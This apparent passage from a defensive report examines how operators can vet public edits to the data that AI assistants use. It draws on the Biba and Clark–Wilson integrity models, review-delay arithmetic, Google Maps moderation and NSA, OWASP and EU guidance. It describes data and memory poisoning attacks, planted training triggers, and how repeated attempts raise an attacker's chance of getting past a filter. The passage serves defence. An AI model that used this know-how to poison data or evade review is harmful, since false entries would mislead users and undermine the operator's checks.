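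Even if an operator can't stop every fake account, it can be enough to make them cost more than the false claim is worth. X requires a verified phone number for Community Notes, which in effect makes the phone companies its authority. Douceur warns that systems relying on someone else's checks can lose their protection when those checks change, and a new source of cheap temporary numbers would weaken X's. Fake accounts are less of a threat to a reviewer who looks at evidence, since the clerk who phones the depot gets the same answer whether the report came from one account or forty.

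### The Biba and Clark–Wilson models

Computer security researchers were working on the same problem before the web existed. The Biba model comes from MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a report Kenneth Biba wrote for the US Air Force. One of the report's examples is a database of interstate transport routes that many people use for unimportant tasks but that the military would depend on in a national emergency. Everyone should therefore be able to read it, but very few people should be able to change it.

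In the model, every user or program $s$ and every piece of data $o$ has an integrity level, $I$. The best-known version, the strict integrity policy, has two main rules:

$$s \text{ may change } o \text{ only if } I(o) \le I(s)$$

$$s \text{ may read } o \text{ only if } I(s) \le I(o)$$

The first rule stops a passenger from changing the timetable. The second stops a trusted program from reading untrusted material, because the program might copy a false claim into something important. Together they prevent information from moving from a lower level to a higher one, even through a chain of programs.

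The second rule has a serious drawback, as the report acknowledges, because it makes much of the data unreadable. The transport assistant couldn't read the local forum, and a trusted program couldn't even open the passenger's message. The report also describes two looser policies. One, the "ring" policy, lets programs read anything but requires them to check it themselves. The AI search agents described earlier worked much like this but did little checking.

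Under the "low-water mark" policy, a program's trust level drops to that of the least trusted thing it has read. An assistant that had read a forum comment could still answer questions but could no longer write to a more trusted shared memory. This should stop text on a web page from becoming a false note in the memory everyone shares. But a program can also lose the right to change files it needs for its work, and only restarting it restores that right.

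None of these policies makes an exception for a passenger who is right, because her integrity level depends on how much the authority trusts her, whatever she has seen at the stop. Biba also defined integrity as keeping to a standard, however good or bad that standard is, so the rules protect a timetable even if it was wrong from the start.

David Clark and David Wilson dealt with this problem in their 1987 paper, *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*. They started from business practices such as bookkeeping, where outside information has to get into the accounts. Their model separates trusted data from unchecked input. Only certified procedures may change the trusted data, and a procedure that takes unchecked input must either turn it into valid trusted data or reject it. Each user may run only certain procedures on certain data, and a log records enough to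 reconstruct what happened. The person who certifies a procedure may not also run it.

This is very close to the split between a proposal and a commit. The passenger's message is the unchecked input, and the clerk's comparison with the depot's timetable is the procedure. Someone the authority doesn't trust can therefore change data it does trust, if the claim passes the check. Certifying the check is difficult because a program can't confirm that a restaurant is good the way it can confirm that a set of accounts balances, and nobody has shown how reliably Grok distinguishes true suggestions from false ones.

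### How long can review take?

Suppose that a reference page gets 20 reads an hour, that 5% of edits are harmful, and that a harmful edit stays up for 48 hours. Each misled reader costs 10 units, while a reader who gets an outdated answer costs 1. With open writing, the average cost per edit is

$$0.05 \times 20 \times 48 \times 10 = 480$$

If reviewers catch 90% of the harmful edits, a tenth of this cost remains, or 48 units. But the good edits, which make up the other 95%, now wait $T$ hours while readers get outdated answers. The total becomes

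$$0.95 \times 20 \times T \times 1 + 48 = 19T + 48$$

The two losses are equal when $T = 432/19$, so review is better if it takes less than about 23 hours. If only 0.5% of edits are harmful, the loss is 48 units with open writing and $19.9T + 4.8$ with review, which lowers the limit to about 2.2 hours.

More generally, the longest review that is still worth having takes

$$T_{\max} = \frac{c\,h\,L\,m}{(1-h)\,d}$$

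where $h$ is the harmful share of edits, $L$ is how many hours a harmful edit lasts, $c$ is the share that reviewers catch, $m$ is the cost of a misled reader and $d$ is the cost of an outdated answer. The number of reads cancels out as long as good and bad edits get the same number.

| Change to the first example | Longest review worth having |
|---|---|
| None | 23 hours |
| Only 0.5% of edits are harmful | 2.2 hours |
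| Harmful edits last 2.5 hours, Wikipedia's average for edits that somebody reverted | 1.2 hours |
| An outdated answer costs as much as a false one | 2.3 hours |
| Harmful edits go to pages with ten times as many reads | 9 days |

The third row helps explain why Wikipedia can leave most of its pages open but the transport authority probably shouldn't, since it has no volunteers on patrol. But the 2.5-hour average leaves out every bad edit that nobody reverted. If one harmful edit in a hundred stayed up for a year, the average would rise to about 90 hours and the limit to about 43. Even then, review might not help much with that edit, because something that fools other editors for a year would probably fool a reviewer too.

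The fourth row fits reports like the one from Canal Street. Sending a passenger to a closed station is about as bad as sending one on a detour around an open station, so a day-long review would be much too slow.

The basic calculation doesn't include the labour of checking edits. In the first example, a two-hour review saves 394 units per edit, so it would still be worthwhile if each check took clerk time worth 100 units. On a page with one read an hour, the review would save only about 20 units, less than the clerk's time is worth.

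It also assumes that reviewers never reject a good edit. If they rejected 5% of them and each of those pages then stayed out of date for another 30 days, the extra cost would be

$$0.95 \times 0.05 \times 20 \times 720 \times 1 = 684$$

That is more than the whole cost of open writing, so review would be the worse option even if it were instant. If contributors got the wrongly rejected edits approved within a week, the extra cost would be about 160 and the limit would be about 14 hours. An operator could therefore gain more from a quick way to challenge rejections than from speeding up the first decision.

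Attackers who pick busy pages move the limit in the other direction, as the last row of the table shows. The nine-day figure assumes that bad edits last as long on those pages as on others. If people removed them ten times faster, the two effects would cancel out and the limit would return to 23 hours. Removal that fast is plausible for an encyclopedia, but less so for the transport assistant's database, because most passengers never see the entries.

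## Approval paths compared

An operator that checks public proposals must choose who checks them and how many to check closely. For a large database of facts, sorting proposals by risk is usually most practical, because a program can approve routine changes and leave the doubtful ones to people. In an example with invented but plausible figures, this cuts checking from 500 hours a week to 38.5 but lets 15 malicious changes through without human review. Other kinds of data stores need different arrangements, and most operators will probably combine several.

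The delays in the table for Wikipedia, Community Notes and Grokipedia come from measurements. Most of the other cells are judgements.

| Approach | Who decides | Typical delay | What gets past it | What it wrongly blocks | Stores it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish and revert | Other users, once the change is live | None; reverted edits on Wikipedia had lasted 2.5 hours on average | Believable falsehoods on pages few people watch, and anything copied before the reversal | Good edits that another user undoes | Public pages with many active editors |
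| Hold for human review | A clerk or trusted editor | Minutes to weeks, depending on staff | Claims the reviewer has no way to check | True reports without evidence, and news that goes stale in the queue | Smaller databases of checkable facts; batches of training data |
| Sort by risk | A program for routine changes, people for the rest | Seconds or minutes for most, longer for flagged ones | Harmful changes that look routine | True changes that look odd | Large databases with many small edits |
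| Agreement among raters | Users who usually disagree | About a day on Community Notes | Falsehoods that don't divide the raters | True claims that one side dislikes, and anything few people rate | Notes on disputed posts; rules about values |
| AI model as judge | The model | About three minutes on Grokipedia, while it was working | False claims in persuasive wording, especially after several tries | True claims that no published source supports | Low-stakes text; a first check before a person's |
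| Private use until promoted | The user at first, then a reviewer | None for the user, a review for everyone else | Mistakes that mislead only the person who made them | Useful reports that nobody promotes | Assistants' memories |

The last column leaves out pages that an AI system retrieves from other people's sites. For those pages, the operator can only decide which sites to allow.

A second check helps most when it fails on different proposals from the first. Suppose two checks each accept 10% of false proposals and reject 10% of true ones. If their mistakes are independent and a proposal has to pass both, only 1% of the false ones get through, but 19% of the true ones fail. If both checks make the same mistakes, the second only adds delay. Two AI models trained on similar text probably share more mistakes than a model and a clerk who verifies proposals by telephone.

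### How Google Maps sorts edits

Google Maps users can suggest changes to a place's name, location, opening hours and other details. Google used to publish some of these edits immediately and moderate them later, but it then began requiring a review first. Google says software now assesses every user's edit before it appears. Contributors can see whether an edit is pending, accepted or not accepted. Google says "not accepted" means it couldn't verify the edit.

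Leader (2025), in *New ways AI helps keep business information trustworthy*, illustrates how risk differs between edits. A coffee house that starts calling itself a café has probably just changed its name, but if a café suddenly becomes a plumber, somebody may have hijacked the listing. In 2024 Google removed more than 10,000 listings run by a group that had posed as real locksmiths, taken over unclaimed profiles, and overcharged customers. The company has since used its Gemini models to train a program that looks for suspicious edits. A fraudster who changes only a locksmith's phone number would presumably be harder for the program to catch, since real locksmiths change their numbers too.

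According to Google's content policy, software removes some contributions by itself and flags others for trained staff. Staff mostly get the cases that software handles badly, such as reviews containing local slang. Google's *Report of Systemic Risk Assessments 2025* (2025) attributes more than 99% of the company's actions against Maps content in the EU to automated detection. It also describes a stricter rule for places like voting sites, whose addresses and phone numbers the public can't edit. This is sensible because a wrong polling address corrected after the election would be corrected too late to help voters.

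Google gives priority to edits from a business's owner. In April 2026 it began emailing verified owners about important edits to their profiles before the edits go live. Owners usually know their opening hours, but they may want to stop an accurate report that the business has closed. Google also reviews owners' edits, which usually takes up to 10 minutes but can take up to 30 days, according to its *Understand what happens to your Business Profile edits*.

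Google's latest counts are hard to interpret. Samantaray (2026) reports in *New ways we're protecting businesses on Maps* that users suggested 80 million updates in 2025 and that Google blocked 79 million "inaccurate or unverified edits". The 80 million may include only edits that got through, which would mean Google blocked about half of the total. If it also included the blocked edits, Google would have rejected almost everything, which seems unlikely. The 2024 figures also fit the first reading, with 94 million edits published and more than 70 million blocked or removed.

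These totals also don't show whether abuse is growing, because they count different things. In *How we kept information on Maps reliable in 2021*, Google counted more than 100 million "abusive" edits. The 2024 figure covers "policy-violating" edits, and the 2025 figure includes edits Google couldn't verify, some of which were probably honest corrections. Google accepts in its risk assessment that some risk of over-moderation remains, and it offers appeals only for certain types of violation. Like Grokipedia's approval rate, a count of blocked edits doesn't measure accuracy, and Google hasn't published what share of the blocked edits were correct.

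Even obvious pranks have got through. Android Authority recalls that in 2016 Trump Tower in New York appeared on the map as "Dump Tower".

### From the map to Gemini's answers

An edit that Google accepts can reach people who never open Google Maps. Google Cloud's *Grounding with Google Maps in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* describes a service that lets other companies' apps use Maps data on more than 250 million places when Gemini answers a question. The data includes opening hours and wheelchair access, and some answers draw on user reviews. An app has to show its Maps sources immediately after the text they support, within one tap or click. The source details are mainly a title, a link and an ID, so a user can't tell from these whether a place's opening hours came from the owner or a passer-by.

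Users in the United States can also suggest edits through Google's own chat feature, Ask Maps, either in conversation or by uploading a photo of a shop's sign (Daniel, 2026, *Ask Maps gets more helpful with food ordering and more*). The software reads the opening hours from the photo and asks the user to confirm them before it submits the suggestion. This should prevent some of the mistakes that happen when an assistant summarises a conversation by itself.

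Users can also leave tips, for example that there is more parking behind a building, and Ask Maps passes them on to others. Daniel says that Google reviews suggested edits for accuracy but doesn't say whether anyone checks tips the same way. Google's general policy is to scan all contributions for suspicious activity, which could catch a spammer but wouldn't show whether the parking exists.

### What a filter saves, and what it misses

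Wichiencharoen (2023), in *How Google Maps protects against fake content*, put the number of contributions to Maps at over 20 million a day, including reviews and photos. At three minutes each, checking them all by hand would take a million hours of work a day, or 125,000 people on eight-hour shifts. The transport authority has a smaller version of the same problem. Suppose it receives 10,000 proposals a week, of which 3% are malicious. It uses a filter that catches 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones:

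$$300 \times 0.95 = 285 \qquad 9{,}700 \times 0.05 = 485$$

The filter flags 770 of the 10,000 proposals and misses 15 malicious ones. Reviewing the flagged proposals at three minutes each takes 38.5 hours, about a week's work for one clerk. Reviewing all 10,000 would take 500 hours, or about thirteen clerks working for a week.

Although the filter is fairly accurate, 63% of the reports it flags are honest. If the authority rejected everything the filter flagged, it would save the clerk's salary but turn away about 25,000 good reports a year. The honest share rises when attacks are rarer. If only 0.3% of reports were malicious, about 95% of the flagged ones would be honest, and a clerk who approved nearly all of them might stop checking closely.

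The clerk's mistakes can matter more than the filter's. If the clerk approved 10% of the 285 malicious proposals, about 28 more would get through, nearly twice as many as the filter missed.

Spot checks wouldn't find many of the 15 malicious changes that the filter missed. Checking a random 2% of the unflagged proposals would take about nine hours a week and catch roughly one malicious change every three weeks. Checking every change to the busiest entries and to those that affect safety would probably be better. If these made up 5% of the unflagged proposals, checking them would add 23 hours of work a week.

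The figure of 15 also assumes that attackers give up after one attempt. If each try has a 5% chance of getting past the filter and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ tries is

$$1 - 0.95^{n}$$

If each try is independent, the attacker's chance of getting a submission approved is 14% after three tries and 51% after 14. Sending the same text again will probably get the same result, which lowers these chances, but an attacker who learns from each rejection could do better.

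The software should therefore limit retries for each entry as well as each account, since an attacker can open more accounts. But if it refused every proposal over an entry's limit, an attacker could use up that limit and stop passengers from correcting the entry. Proposals over the limit should go to the clerk instead.

### One proposal from start to finish

Suppose the passenger at Harbour Street tells the assistant that the last weekday tram now leaves at 00:10, not 00:40. She doesn't need to show an identity document, but the system links her message to an account and counts how many proposals that account has submitted and that entry has received this week. This makes flooding and repeated attempts harder.

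The assistant then asks when she noticed the change and whether she can send a photo of the timetable at the stop. A clerk may have no way to check a claim that comes without evidence. A photo shows the clerk what to look for, though it isn't proof because it could be old or fake. The system accepts the report without a photo, since she may already be walking home.

The system attaches a provenance label to each proposal, recording the user's original words, the time, the photo and the account. If the account later turns out to belong to a taxi firm, the authority can use these labels to find everything else the firm proposed. Dash and colleagues found that current agents have no robust way to track where their stored memories came from, so they may be unable to do this kind of search.

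Her proposal goes into a staging copy of the database that the public assistant can't read, so unchecked claims don't appear in its answers. A program compares the proposed time with related entries in this copy. It finds that the night bus entry lists a connection with the 00:40 tram, and that two other passengers have reported the same change. The comparison is meant to catch edits that seem fine separately but cause problems together. The program shouldn't reject a proposal just because it conflicts with an existing entry, since every real timetable change conflicts with the old entry at first.

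The clerk now makes the decision, which is the main protection against a false claim. The depot's timetable shows that, as of this week, the last tram leaves at 00:10 from Monday to Thursday but still leaves at 00:40 on Fridays. The clerk therefore approves a narrower change than the passenger asked for and corrects the night bus entry too.

Before the commit, the system tests a copy of the assistant that uses the staging database. The test questions cover the last tram on a Tuesday, the last tram on a Friday, and how to get home from Harbour Street at 00:20. A correct entry can still produce a wrong answer, for instance if the assistant ignores the days of the week. If the assistant gives 00:10 for Friday, the clerk can reword the entry before any passenger sees the mistake.

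The commit saves the new version, with its start date and the clerk's name, alongside the old one. Over the next few days, the system monitors complaints about the entry and any unusual rise in new proposals, which gives the first chance to notice a mistake that everyone missed. If the depot had sent the wrong timetable, the clerk could restore the old time in seconds. But the rollback also has to cover the night bus entry and any memory in which the assistant saved the wrong time, and it won't correct the answer for passengers who have already read it.

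If the clerk rejects the proposal, the passenger learns why and can appeal to a different clerk with more evidence. In the earlier calculation, wrongly rejecting corrections could do more harm than having no review at all.

A report of a broken lift needs a shorter approval path. A station employee could confirm it, and the system could then add it with an expiry time.

Nobody seems to have tested the whole sequence, so how much each step would add is unclear. The closest evidence comes from Kearns, whose redesigned medical system, which had several controls, reduced successful poisoning and raised the share of accurate reports from 72.5% to 86.5%. Tighter controls therefore don't have to make a system less useful, but Kearns attributes the improvement to the redesign as a whole, not to any single control.

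### When the content is already in a model

The clerk can restore the tram time because the database stores it in one place. If a model learns a false time in training, developers can't simply remove it and leave the rest unchanged, because each training example slightly adjusts a very large number of parameters that also reflect many other examples.

Suppose the authority trains its assistant on a copy of the database in June, and a clerk finds in July that a taxi firm planted false entries about night trams in May. The clerk can restore the database in minutes. To repair the model, the authority could restore the version from before June, but it would lose everything the model has learned since. It could retrain from a corrected copy of the data, but this is slow and expensive, and only works if the clerk has found all the false entries. Or it could train the current model further on the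 correct times, which is cheaper but may leave traces of the false fact that direct questions don't reveal.

*AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in four countries, suggests outnumbering a few poisoned examples with clean data, but notes that this can't fix a model that has already been trained. The experiments with planted triggers suggest that it may be unreliable even during training.

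The problem can also spread, since developers may build further models on the poisoned one. It is therefore much better to finish the checks before anyone makes the training copy. For Wikipedia's snapshots, the NSA recommends a review period much like the one Carlini and colleagues proposed. It also recommends that whoever changes a dataset sign the new version cryptographically, and that developers check the database's certificate before each training run and stop if the check fails. These measures can reveal tampering since the last signature, but not a false entry that a clerk approved, because the clerk's signature on it would be valid.

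### What guidance and law require

Under the NSA guidance, which doesn't forbid public input, developers should verify a model each time they add new data or user feedback, and protect that feedback as carefully as other training data. This standard applies to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings too. Developers should also use only authoritative sources as far as possible. A strict reading would exclude the passenger's report, but if the clerk confirms it with the depot, the entry has an authoritative source.

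Some of the advice is weaker. For data collected from the web, NSA recommends trusting an item only if it appears on many sites. This would stop a lone planted page, but false claims can spread by copying, as the hot-dog ranking did, and one person can run several sites. The guidance also suggests that sudden changes in a model's performance probably come from an attack and slow ones from ordinary changes in the data. That may be a useful first guess, but a targeted attack on one tram time would hardly affect overall performance. The agencies acknowledge that they can't yet prescribe precise methods for filtering web-scale training data.

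None of this is compulsory for most organisations. In its announcement *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), the US cybersecurity agency CISA only encourages federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review the guidance. The NIST report *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which lists Tay among its cases, provides standard terms and a classification of attacks that includes poisoning. NIST describes its advice as voluntary.

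OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software security risks, includes poisoning in two of them. Its 2025 list for language-model applications has an entry called "Data and Model Poisoning", and its list for agents has one called "Memory and Context Poisoning". The boundaries between entries aren't always obvious. Kearns put the attack on the medical knowledge base under the agent entry. On the language-model list, Kearns counted it as prompt injection because the planted text contained instructions. A false tram time contains no instructions, so it would fit better under poisoning.

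Article 15 of the EU AI Act will be binding only for systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. It requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including measures against data poisoning where appropriate. If a system keeps learning after release, its developers must also reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into it. The article doesn't prescribe a particular approval path.

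Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the EU postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. An assistant that only tells passengers when trams leave probably isn't high-risk, so Article 15 wouldn't stop the authority from letting passengers edit the assistant's entries directly.
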